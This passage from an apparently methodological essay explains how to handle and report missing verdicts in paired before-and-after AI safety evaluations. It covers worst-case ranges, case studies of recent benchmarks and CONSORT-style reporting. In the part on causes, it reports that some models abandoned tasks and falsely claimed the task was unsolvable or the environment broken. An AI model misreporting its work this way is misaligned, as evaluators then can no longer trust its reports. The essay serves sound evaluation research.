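The ends of the range may be very unlikely. A *tipping point* analysis shows how bad the missing results would have to be to change a decision. ICH gives it as an example of how to test a trial's conclusions.

Suppose the team in case A decided in advance to deploy the change only if it improved safety by at least 15 points. If k of the 20 missing runs were unsafe, the score change is (44 − k) / 200. This equals 15 points when k is 14, so the improvement falls below the threshold only if at least 15 of the missing runs were unsafe.

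Of the 100 comparable prompts that were safe before and have an after verdict, only 6 were unsafe afterwards, so the missing runs would need an unsafe rate of 75% instead of 6%. The team can reasonably dismiss this possibility if the logs show that an outage caused the gaps and that the prompts ran in random order. The team cannot dismiss it if the grader's provider blocks text that contains dangerous instructions, because the missing runs may then be mostly unsafe.

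The answer depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 20 points, 5 unsafe runs would be enough. In the safety-filter example, the improvement falls below 15 points only if at least 21 of the 22 missing verdicts take their least favourable value. The team therefore has to set the threshold before it sees the results; otherwise it could choose one that the evaluation passes comfortably.

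### Combining the range with a confidence interval

A confidence interval reflects uncertainty from the limited number of prompts and from variation in the model's answers, while the worst-to-best range reflects uncertainty from missing verdicts. Adding prompts will narrow the confidence interval but not the worst-to-best range if the same share of verdicts goes missing.

An interactive demonstration, also titled *Partial Identification*, shows this for an ordinary treatment study, where researchers see only one of two possible outcomes for each person. The Manski range there is 100 percentage points wide, whether the study has 100 people or 5,000. The range for a paired evaluation is much narrower because it normally observes both outcomes.

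To combine the two kinds of uncertainty, the evaluators can fill in the missing verdicts in the least favourable way, calculate a 95% confidence interval from that table, and keep its lower end. They then do the same with the most favourable table and keep the upper end. For the safety-filter example, the results are:

| | 200 prompts | 2,000 prompts, same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval from complete pairs | 12.6 to 27.4 points | 17.6 to 22.4 points |
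| Worst-to-best range | 14 to 25 points | 14 to 25 points |
| Combined interval | 6.5 to 32.3 points | 11.6 to 27.3 points |

With 2,000 prompts, the ordinary confidence interval is narrow, but it excludes more than half of the results possible given the missing verdicts. The combined interval is still well above zero in both columns, so the conclusion that the filter helps holds whatever the missing verdicts would have been.

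The combined interval is slightly wider than necessary if it only needs to contain the true score change. The true value can't be near both ends of a wide range at once, so the evaluators can use a multiplier of about 1.64 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. For 200 prompts, this gives an interval of 7.7 to 31.1 points.

### Whether a wide range is useful

Critics often object that worst-case ranges are too wide to be useful, which is fair when a report publishes only the range. These ranges include results that nobody believes. Case A's lower end requires all 20 missing runs to be unsafe, although only 6% of comparable runs were. A reader who sees 12 to 22 points may learn less than one who sees a good estimate of 21.

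The range is still useful because many decisions don't need a precise number. If a team requires an improvement of 10 points, a range of 12 to 22 is enough, apart from chance variation. If it requires 15, the missing verdicts could determine whether the result meets that requirement. Each recovered verdict narrows the range by half a point, so having people grade 10 of the 20 missing answers in case A would halve its width, whatever they found.

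Evaluators can also narrow the range by stating an assumption, for example that the missing runs in case A were at most five times as likely to be unsafe as comparable runs. At most 6 of the 20 would then be unsafe, and the range would be 19 to 22 points. A reader who finds the assumption too generous can recalculate with a different factor.

Sometimes the range is too wide to support a decision. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a grader for which 130 of 500 pairs had no usable result, mainly because it refused medical texts. Its agreement across the two wordings could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%. They published the range anyway, preferring it to "a point estimate resting on an assumption nobody can check". Chen and colleagues found that one model gave no valid answer in 95.2% of runs, so the range for its accuracy would have been about 95 points wide. A reader could learn little about those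 runs from the remaining 5%, and the useful response was to fix the token limit and run the test again.

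## How recent paired studies have reported incomplete pairs

Four recent studies show how researchers have handled incomplete pairs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the design described here, because it tested a small model before and after safety training. It also compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave AI agents a prohibited office task and a permitted version of the same task. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) compared answers to the same harmful request in different languages. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested ability, not safety, by giving the same questions to three successive OpenAI models.

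Changing the rule for handling runs without a usable result moved some of these comparisons by a tenth of a percentage point and others by almost eight points. In one comparison, the choice of rule determined whether harm appeared to rise or fall.

### Pairs dropped after an unanswered question

In one of Zhao and Lin's tasks, a supervisor asks an agent to register a payment of 86,400 and to approve it if it is within the supervisor's limit. The limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. In the prohibited version, the notice is already in force, so the agent should not approve the payment. In the permitted version, the notice takes effect later, so the agent should approve it. A model that always refuses or always approves therefore fails one of the two versions.

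The study's main paired measure combines the two:

paired score = pairs in which the agent avoided the prohibited action and completed the permitted task / pairs counted

Each of 12 models attempted 188 pairs in three rounds, or 564 pairs per model. The agents could ask the user to verify a request, but for some permitted tasks the benchmark had no reply prepared, so the agent received an empty one. Zhao and Lin call such a run void and drop its pair. They report 174 void runs among 6,768 permitted runs (2.6%), give the number for each model, and recalculate every score with the void pairs counted as failures. This lowers the paired score by between 0.2 and 7.7 percentage points. Six of the models show how much the rule can matter:

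| Model | Void pairs | Successful pairs | Score, void pairs dropped | Score, void pairs counted as failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8 | 501 | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 503 | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 26 | 448 | 83.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 448 | 80.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT 6 Luna | 67 | 321 | 64.6% | 56.9% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 3 | 316 | 56.3% | 56.0% |

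The largest shift is for GPT 6 Luna, which had far more void pairs than any other model. Its score is 64.6% (321 of 497 pairs) when void pairs are dropped and 56.9% (321 of 564) when they are counted as failures. The 7.7-point fall equals the original score multiplied by the share of pairs that were void (11.9%).

The rule also affects comparisons between models. GPT 6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 2.7 points when void pairs are excluded, although both succeeded on 448 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 swap ranks. GPT 6 Luna's lead over Seed 2.1 Turbo shrinks from 8.3 points to less than one.

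Both rules are open to objection. Counting a void run as a failure penalises an agent for asking a question that may have been sensible and that a real user would usually have answered. Dropping the run assumes that the agent would have succeeded as often as it did on other pairs. The published counts imply that GPT 6 Luna had avoided the prohibited action in about 60 of its 67 void pairs, so at most that many could have become successes. Its score over all 564 pairs therefore lies between 57% and about 68%. Zhao and Lin acknowledge that recalculating the score cannot establish what would have happened if a user had answered.

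Only runs on permitted tasks can be void, because on a prohibited task an agent that asks for verification and takes no prohibited action counts as safe, whether or not it gets a reply. The better remedy for void runs is to write the missing replies, which Zhao and Lin did for two follow-up experiments. None of the 4,524 runs in those experiments was void.

### Retried errors

Xu and Wu gave 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model name in the request. They sorted every response into one of six categories: correct, wrong, format failure, refusal, truncation and API error (a failed request to the provider). They exclude API errors from the denominator and report their rate separately. They keep refusals, format failures and truncations in the denominator and count them as failures of the model.

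They repeated each failed request until it succeeded, so the final 135,000 responses contained no API errors to remove. They do not report how many requests they repeated. This omission is not a sign of bias, but readers cannot tell whether the retries replaced a few responses or thousands.

Zhao and Lin also reran runs that ended in an infrastructure error and scored only the completed runs. For a later experiment with 5,058 runs, they report 24 retries affecting 17 runs (0.3%), so readers can see that the retries could hardly have changed the overall result.

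A failure can also affect which questions enter a study. Xu and Wu chose their three benchmarks by testing 11 candidates on a small sample, looking for questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time. The test of one candidate, ComplexBench, did not finish, and they list it as incomplete in their results. ComplexBench had 11 suitable questions out of 30 in the unfinished test, compared with 17 for the benchmark they chose in the same category.

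Xu and Wu use "inconclusive" in the statistical sense, as Nguy does. They report the share of inconclusive questions for every comparison, which ranges from 7.6% to 24.7%. All of these questions had 50 scored answers from each model.

### Blocks, empty replies and format failures

Many runs with no usable answer are not counted as missing, because the scoring rule assigns them an outcome. Zhao and Lin score a provider's block as a safe outcome on a prohibited task and as a failure on a permitted one, because anyone who deploys the model would get the same result. Blocks ended 10 of the 13,500 runs, all on prohibited tasks and 8 on the same task. Removing them changes no model's safety rate by more than 0.1 points.

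Blocks and empty replies were much more common when Latif and colleagues gave harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Of 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a public set of safety test prompts, the provider blocked 96 and the model returned nothing for another 115. The researchers counted all 211 as safe, which gives an unsafe rate of 2.5%. They also report a rate of 3.0% among the 989 answers that the grader read. They note that the 2.5% figure mixes the provider's filtering with the model's behaviour.

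They treated missing answers differently for VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained for reasoning. It wrote its reasoning first and then an answer, but often never reached the answer. Only 765 of the 1,200 requests have one, and 140 of those answers were unsafe:

| Treatment of the 435 missing answers | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Leave out | 140/765 (18.3%) |
| Count as safe | 140/1,200 (11.7%) |
| Count as unsafe | 575/1,200 (47.9%) |

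Latif and colleagues report the first two rates and reject the lower one because a missing answer is not a refusal. The third row follows from their counts. If safety training taught this model to finish its answers, fewer answers would be missing even if the model became no safer. Counting missing answers as safe could then make the training look harmful.

The format failures in Xu and Wu's study had a similar effect. One of their benchmarks tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and its official scoring program has a strict and a loose mode. The loose mode ignores certain differences in surface formatting. Format failures rose from 771 of 15,000 responses for GPT-5.5 to 1,352 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

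| Treatment of format failures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (strict) | 64.6% | 60.7% | −3.9 points |
| Leave out | 68.1% | 66.8% | −1.4 points |
| Ignore surface formatting (loose) | 69.8% | 69.8% | −0.04 points |

The middle row is calculated from the published counts. Xu and Wu publish the strict and loose results and argue that each suits a different user. A misplaced symbol may break a program that reads the model's output, but a person would hardly notice it. The loose mode is usually more relevant to a safety evaluation.

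Unusable answers can also make a model look safer than it is when graders count them as harmless. Nawal and colleagues audited answers that their grader had labeled non-harmful, from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model either declined because of language difficulties or produced something generic, confused or incoherent. These runs all had a verdict, so a count of missing verdicts would not have included them.

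Scoring code can create the same problem by omitting a check. The original code for Zhao and Lin's benchmark did not test for harm in 121 of the 188 permitted tasks, so a model could complete one of those tasks, do something prohibited along the way and still pass. They added the checks and rescored the saved runs, and twelve runs on permitted tasks now count as harmful.

Their main scores come from records of what the agents did, without a grader model. They used a grader only to judge whether the agent had noticed the risk, and it gave no usable verdict on nine runs. Six of the nine were on prohibited tasks, and the agent had done harm in three of those six, compared with 12% of all runs on prohibited tasks. Six runs are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the concern that graders fail more often on harmful material.

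### Complete pairs and overall rates

Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, a model with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. They gave each version the same 1,636 harmful requests in both modes, without changing its weights. Switching reasoning on raised the unsafe rate at every size. They calculated the rise from all available answers in each mode and again from complete pairs only:

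| Model size (parameters) | Incomplete pairs | Rise, each mode separately | Rise, complete pairs | Range over all possible missing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 29 | 5.7 points | 6.2 points | 4.8 to 6.5 points |
| 1.7 billion | 12 | 9.1 points | 9.2 points | 8.8 to 9.5 points |
| 4 billion | 32 | 2.5 points | 3.2 points | 2.1 to 4.1 points |
| 8 billion | 10 | 1.7 points | 1.7 points | 1.6 to 2.2 points |

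The number of incomplete pairs and the ranges can be calculated from the published counts. Every range is entirely above zero, so the missing answers could not have reversed the direction of the result at any size.

Almost all the missing answers were in reasoning mode. Of the 82 requests answered only with reasoning off, more than half had received an unsafe answer, compared with 28% of all requests with reasoning off. Dropping the incomplete pairs therefore lowers the unsafe rate with reasoning off and makes the rise with reasoning on look larger. The distortion is small only because at most 2% of pairs were incomplete.

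A few missing answers can still matter when a result is close to a threshold. For the largest model, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The p-value could be from roughly 0.015 to 0.08, depending on how the 10 missing answers would have turned out.

Latif and colleagues also used a measure that counts a run as unsafe if either the visible reasoning or the answer is unsafe. This gives almost every pair a result, since a run without an answer still has reasoning to grade. The rises are larger on this measure, from 5.2 to 13.4 points. But the two modes aren't graded alike, because a run with reasoning off can be counted as unsafe only for its answer.

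Nawal and colleagues had many more incomplete pairs, mostly because models declined to fetch a web page. Each request asked for help with something harmful and included the page's address. If the model declined to fetch the page, there was no later answer to grade. The study's harm rate covers only runs in which the model fetched the page and its answer received a usable label. A paired comparison needs a fetched page and a usable label under both language conditions.

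Whether a model fetches the page can itself depend on the language. This makes it a post-treatment variable, and the effect on the results is large. For four commercial models, averages from the published rates show three different changes when the request is in Haitian Creole instead of English:

| Measure | English | Haitian Creole | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of all graded answers | 46.5% | 44.9% | −1.6 points |
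| Harmful share, only requests with a graded answer in both languages | – | – | at least +19.4 points |
| Harmful answers as a share of all requests | about 18% | about 36% | about +18 points |

Harm rose sharply on requests with graded answers in both languages. Nawal and colleagues report that this paired increase ranged from 19.4 to 39.1 points across six languages. Harm appeared to fall slightly on the first measure because the models fetched far more pages for requests in Haitian Creole, and the answers to these additional requests were harmful less often than the others, which lowered the average.

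In the last row, a declined request counts as harmless, so nearly every request stays in the calculation. The figure is an approximation, the rate of fetching multiplied by the rate of harm, and it assumes that almost all answers had a usable label. Nawal and colleagues also report this kind of measure. It is probably the most useful of the three for a safety decision, because it shows how often a harmful request leads to a harmful answer. The paired figure is better for testing whether the same request gets a worse answer in another language.

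They also tested the language of the answer, keeping the request in English. When the four commercial models had to answer in the language of the web page, harm rose from 50.3% to 57.4% on requests for which the models fetched the page under both instructions. The models saw the instruction before deciding whether to fetch, so the researchers also report the comparison over all fetched pages. For their test of request languages, they report that 81% to 96% of the requests for which a model fetched the page in English also had a graded answer in the other language, depending on the language and the type of model.

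### Before and after safety training

Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B to refuse harmful requests by repeatedly making small random changes to its weights and moving the weights towards the changes that scored best. They then gave the original and the retrained model 200 harmful requests, eight times each. They report the result under two rules:

| What the grader read | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Score change |
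|---|---|---|---|
| The complete output, including reasoning | 15.4% | 9.9% | 5.5 points |
| The final answer only, where there was one | 16.6% | 10.4% | 6.2 points |

Every request had at least one recorded answer from each version, so all 200 pairs count under both rules. Individual attempts could still be missing from the second row. A request with one recorded answer counts as much as a request with eight, as with repeated attempts in Inspect.

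Every attempt in the first row gets a verdict because the grader is instructed to label an output safe if it breaks off before any substantial harmful content appears. The effect on the score change depends on which version broke off more often. The training gave no reward for an output without an answer, which may have taught the retrained model to finish more often. If so, more unfinished outputs would have counted as safe before training than after, and the 5.5-point change would understate the improvement.

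Comparing the two rules also reveals some inconsistency in the grader. In 41 of the original model's 1,600 attempts and 24 of the retrained model's, it labeled the answer unsafe but labeled the complete output, which contains that answer, safe. Counting all of these as unsafe would raise the improvement to about 6.5 points. The conclusion that the training helped holds under all three calculations.

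Zhao and Lin report a before-and-after comparison with no incomplete pairs. They gave three models the same prohibited tasks before and after copying the relevant company records into the prompt, and the share of runs with a prohibited action fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Across the five prompt changes they tested, they report 1,740 runs, with no void runs, one infrastructure retry and seven runs that reached the limit on tool use. The drop can't be due to missing verdicts, since there were none, but the timing of the runs may account for part of it because the unchanged prompts came from an earlier experiment.

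The comparisons differ in which runs they drop and how much they disclose about them:

| Comparison | What the pair consists of | What leaves the denominator | Number published | Result under another rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Lin, office tasks | A prohibited task and its permitted version | Pairs in which the agent's question got no reply | 174 of 6,768 permitted runs, with a count for each model | Yes: 0.2 to 7.7 points lower if they count as failed |
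| Xu and Wu, model upgrades | The same question to two OpenAI models | API errors, although retries left none | Zero in the final data; no count of retries | Yes, for format failures: a fall of 3.9 points becomes 0.04 |
| Nawal and colleagues, languages | The same harmful request under two language conditions | Requests without a fetched page and a usable label under both | Yes, for request languages: 81% to 96% of requests fetched in English | Yes: all graded answers, and harmful answers per request |
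| Latif and colleagues, reasoning mode | The same request with reasoning on and off | Requests without an answer in both modes | Yes, as the number of complete pairs: 10 to 32 of 1,636 incomplete | Yes: each mode separately, and with the reasoning included |
| Latif and colleagues, safety training | The same request before and after training | No requests; attempts without an answer leave the answer-only rate | Every request had at least one answer | Yes: 5.5 points for complete outputs, 6.2 for answers only |

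## What a complete report contains

The studies in the previous section each chose their own way to report incomplete pairs, and official guidance does not provide a common one. In 2026, government AI institutes published or contributed to four documents on how to run and report evaluations. Three leave open whether a failed run belongs in the denominator, and a detailed commentary on the fourth mentions no rule on this. Clinical trials have had a reporting standard since 1996, and its requirements on lost participants suit paired safety evaluations well.

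### Guidance on AI evaluations

Only one of the four documents discusses whether to drop failed runs, fill them in or leave the gaps. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write that the choice depends on the goals of the analysis. In their example, which looks for refusals in the logs of hacking tests, they filtered out empty and incomplete runs and kept 1,247 transcripts from four models. They don't report how many runs they removed, and since 1,247 is not divisible by four, the number of transcripts kept cannot be the same for every model. Filtering this way does little harm when the aim is to find out what refusals look like, but a team that did the same in a before-and-after comparison would lose track of its incomplete pairs.

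*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more practical advice on failures. The network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, asks evaluators to document each problem, decide whether to rerun the affected part, and record what they did. It also asks them to sort failures into categories and keep complete logs for both the tested model and the grader. The document mainly covers tests of ability, and excludes tests of safeguards (even automated refusal tests), AI agents, and how a model is inclined to behave. A before-and-after test of a safety filter is therefore outside its scope, but the advice on logs and failures applies equally well to such a test.

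The network builds on AI 800-2, a draft guideline by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and the network was still citing the draft in July. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST recommends debugging evaluations, qualifying claims, and considering whether to publish results for each item as well as averages. The comment mentions no rule for failed runs. Results for each item would let readers count the missing verdicts, but only if the evaluators list the items without one. A team could publish 180 rows from a test of 200 prompts and appear to have followed the advice.

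The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to deliberately cause timeouts and service errors to test how well agents handle them. In such a test, a run that fails after a timeout counts as a result, not a missing value.

The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, contributed by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, asks evaluators to report confidence intervals, known limitations and the extent to which people checked automated grading. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Suppose instead that ten questions had no verdict and the model answered 75 of the other 90 correctly. The interval would be almost the same, 74% to 90%, and would not show that ten verdicts were missing. The post also asks evaluators to disclose "unknowns in the measurement process", which could reasonably include missing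 verdicts, but it gives no method for disclosing them.

### What carries over from clinical trials

CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a checklist for reports of randomised trials. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a flow diagram. New items require researchers to define who is included in each analysis and explain how they handled missing data. A revised item requires the number of participants with available data and the number analysed, for each outcome and each group. The checklist also includes losses and exclusions in each group after randomisation.

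The reason for counting these people also applies to incomplete pairs. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* points out that participants excluded after allocation are unlikely to be representative of everyone in the study. The diagram has already spread beyond medicine. The Innovation Growth Lab's *CONSORT Flow Diagram* (2026) offers it as a template for experiments in general and recommends it for spotting bias from participants who drop out.

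Most boxes in the CONSORT diagram have an equivalent in a paired evaluation. In the safety-filter example, they would contain these numbers:

| Box in the trial diagram | Equivalent in a paired evaluation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | Planned runs | 200 | 200 |
| Lost to follow-up (give reasons) | Runs without a verdict | 6 | 16 |
| Excluded from analysis (give reasons) | Runs with a verdict that the evaluators drop because the other run in the pair has none | 14 | 4 |
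| Analysed | Runs in complete pairs | 180 | 180 |

The "excluded" row shows that the complete-pair estimate discards 18 valid verdicts, which a report listing only missing verdicts would not reveal.

The diagram also needs a separate count of pairs that lack both verdicts. A trial participant normally belongs to one group, so researchers can add up the losses in the two branches. Here, each prompt goes through both branches and can lose its verdict in each, as two prompts do in the example, so adding the losses would count those prompts twice.

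CONSORT requires researchers to disclose how they handled missing data but does not tell them which method to use, so it would not settle whether to drop a pair with missing data or count it as unchanged. The evidence that CONSORT improves reporting is indirect. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, which found that journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. They acknowledge that this does not prove endorsement was the cause, since better journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT.

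### A model report

In case A, 20 runs made after the change lack a verdict, all on prompts that the model handled safely before it. The table shows how a team could report this hypothetical case, with invented causes and retries. No guidance document prescribes this layout. The CONSORT requirements in the last column apply to trials, so an AI evaluator would be adopting them voluntarily. Lines marked "None" in that column are included because they matter to the arithmetic of incomplete pairs.

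| Line | Case A | Closest published requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Planned pairs | 200 | CONSORT: number randomised |
| Complete pairs | 180 | CONSORT: number analysed |
| Improved, worsened and unchanged pairs | 50, 6 and 124 (30 unsafe both times, 94 safe both times) | None |
| Complete-pair estimate | 44/180 = 24.4 points (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 31.8) | AAIMES Network: confidence interval |
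| Incomplete pairs | 20: none missing before only, 20 missing after only, none missing both | CONSORT: losses in each group |
| Causes | Inconclusive: 11 unreadable grades, 6 cut-off answers with a harmless beginning. Errored: 3 server faults | CONSORT: reasons for losses |
| Known verdicts in incomplete pairs | 20 safe before | None |
| Worst-to-best range | 12 to 22 points, over all 200 pairs | None |
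| Range combined with chance variation | 3.6 to 28.7 points | None |
| Retries | Before: 5 runs retried, 5 recovered. After: 7 retried, 4 recovered | International Network: record of problems and remedies |

The complete-pair estimate belongs in the table but not in the headline, because it lies above the worst-to-best range. A summary could read: "The share of unsafe answers fell by 12 to 22 percentage points across 200 prompts, 20 of which have no verdict after the change. If those 20 prompts behaved like the others that were safe before, the fall was about 21 points." In the safety-filter example, the complete-pair estimate of 20 points is within the range of 14 to 25, so the team could reasonably lead with it and give the range in the same sentence.

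The causes in the table need to come from the logs, not from the model's own account. Dubois and colleagues found that some models abandoned a task and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. They classified these runs as indirect refusals. In a safety test, recording the same claim as a server fault would count the model's behaviour as a missing verdict.

### Rules to fix before the runs

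The International Network considers it best practice for evaluators to agree on and document their approach before they start testing, which researchers call preregistration. It does not list rules for missing verdicts. For case A, the team could commit to these:

- **Retries:** Repeat an errored run at most twice, with the same settings before and after the change, and record every retry.
- **Unreadable grades:** Grade the saved answer once more. Do not generate a new answer.
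- **Cut-off answers:** Count the run as unsafe if the visible part is unsafe. Otherwise count it as inconclusive.
- **Exclusions:** Remove a prompt only if the prompt itself is faulty, and check all 200 without looking at the verdicts.
- **Decision:** Deploy the change if it improves safety by at least 15 points. If the worst-to-best range extends to both sides of 15, have people grade the missing answers first.

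The last rule would apply here, because the range is 12 to 22 points. People could grade the 11 answers with unreadable grades straight away, which would narrow the range from 10 points wide to 4.5. The team can see from the list of causes that these answers exist and need no new runs.

A team may have to change a rule during the evaluation, for instance if an outage outlasts the permitted retries. CONSORT requires researchers to report important changes to a trial, with reasons, and the same practice would work for AI evaluations.

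Exclusions need particular care because they can change a result more than missing verdicts do. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) judged 25 of the 50 tasks in a test of airline customer service agents faulty, for example because the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. The score was the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed in five out of five attempts. Excluding the faulty tasks raised the average for 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents averaged less than 2% on the excluded tasks.

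The exclusions may well be correct. The researchers checked each task by hand, and the models that helped them did not see whether the agent had passed. But they developed their criteria by looking at tasks that almost every agent failed, so they may have missed faulty tasks that agents passed by mistake. A safety team would have a worse version of this problem if it looked for faulty prompts only among the unsafe after runs, because it would remove unsafe results and keep safe ones from equally faulty prompts. Kirgis and colleagues published the average both with and without the excluded tasks, and a safety team should do the same.

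### Objections to separate reporting

Ten lines per comparison is too much for a table covering a dozen models. Most readers need only the score, the number of complete pairs out of the number planned, and the worst-to-best range. The rest can go in an appendix, and if every pair is complete, one clause saying so is enough. The Canadian institute recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. That approach suits missing verdicts. The counts are harmless to publish, but a list of the dangerous prompts that break a new filter should probably go only to the filter's developer.

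Cost is a more serious objection. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having a strong model read very long logs several times can be prohibitively expensive, and that an evaluator with a fixed budget might prefer to run more tasks. But they argue that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs. They do not measure this, but arithmetic supports it for missing verdicts, because adding prompts does not narrow the worst-to-best range if the same share fails.

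Counting the missing verdicts takes almost no work, since the software already records how each run ended. Finding the causes takes longer. Someone could read the 20 runs in case A in an afternoon if the answers are short, but *Propensity Inference* had tens of thousands of failed samples and searched the error messages instead. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. They could sensibly start by counting the missing verdicts on each side, then read a random sample of those runs.

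A separate "inconclusive" category could also hide bad results. Suppose the team in case A relabels the after runs of its 6 worsened pairs as inconclusive. The complete-pair estimate then rises from 24.4 to 28.7 points (50/174), although the model has not changed. This is a good reason not to publish the complete-pair estimate alone, but it is a weaker argument against the category itself, because the low end of the worst-to-best range does not move:

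original low end = (80 − 36 − 20) / 200 = 12 points

low end after relabeling = (80 − 30 − 26) / 200 = 12 points

The low end already counts every missing "after" verdict as unsafe, so moving unsafe runs into that group changes only the high end, from 22 to 25 points. If decisions depend on the low end, the team has no reason to overuse the category. It could still cheat by rerunning the 6 prompts until the answers came out safe, which would raise the low end to 15 points and meet the threshold for deployment. The retry rule and the published count of retries are meant to prevent this.

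Without an "inconclusive" category, graders would have to label doubtful answers "safe" or "unsafe", which would not make the results more honest. Dubois and colleagues recommend giving graders an "other" option for cases that don't fit the categories, partly because such cases can show evaluators what the categories miss.

### When too few complete pairs remain

A fixed limit, such as giving no headline figure if more than 10% of pairs are incomplete, does not work because the share of incomplete pairs does not determine whether the results show an improvement. Take a test of 200 prompts in which 190 answers were unsafe before a change. Afterwards, 80 runs have no verdict and the other 120 are all safe. Although 40% of the pairs are incomplete, the improvement is at least 55 points. In another test of 200 prompts, 12 answers were unsafe before the change and 9 afterwards, with 4 verdicts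 missing from the second set of runs. Only 2% of the pairs are incomplete, but the improvement could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5 points, so the change may have made the model slightly less safe.

The formula for the low end gives a more useful test. The missing verdicts cannot reverse an improvement if

unsafe before − unsafe after > missing after

where both unsafe counts include only runs with a verdict. If the team needs an improvement of a certain size, it can put the required number of prompts on the right-hand side as well. For 15 points in case A, that number is 30, and the condition fails because 44 is less than 20 + 30.

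The number of complete pairs is also a poor guide to whether chance could explain the result. The exact two-sided version of McNemar's test ignores unchanged pairs and needs at least six changed pairs to reach the usual 5% significance level, even if every change is an improvement. An evaluation with 20 complete pairs could therefore have enough changes to reach significance when one with 200 does not.

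The distribution of missing verdicts can matter more than their number. If all 20 prompts on biological weapons had no verdicts, the remaining 180 would support a headline result for the other topics but not for biological weapons. A headline result for the whole test set would depend on the assumption that the change worked equally well on biological weapons.

A team can set a limit on missing verdicts for its own evaluation. With 200 prompts, each missing verdict can put the low end of the range at most half a point further below the true improvement. If the team expects an improvement of 20 points and needs 15, it can tolerate 10 missing verdicts across the two sides, before allowing for chance variation. If it needs only 5 points, it can tolerate 30. Requiring every team to meet the same limit would give teams a reason to mislabel runs, since a team slightly over the limit could meet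 it by calling a few inconclusive runs safe. The Canadian institute similarly warns that overly rigid standards for evaluation reporting in general could encourage gaming.
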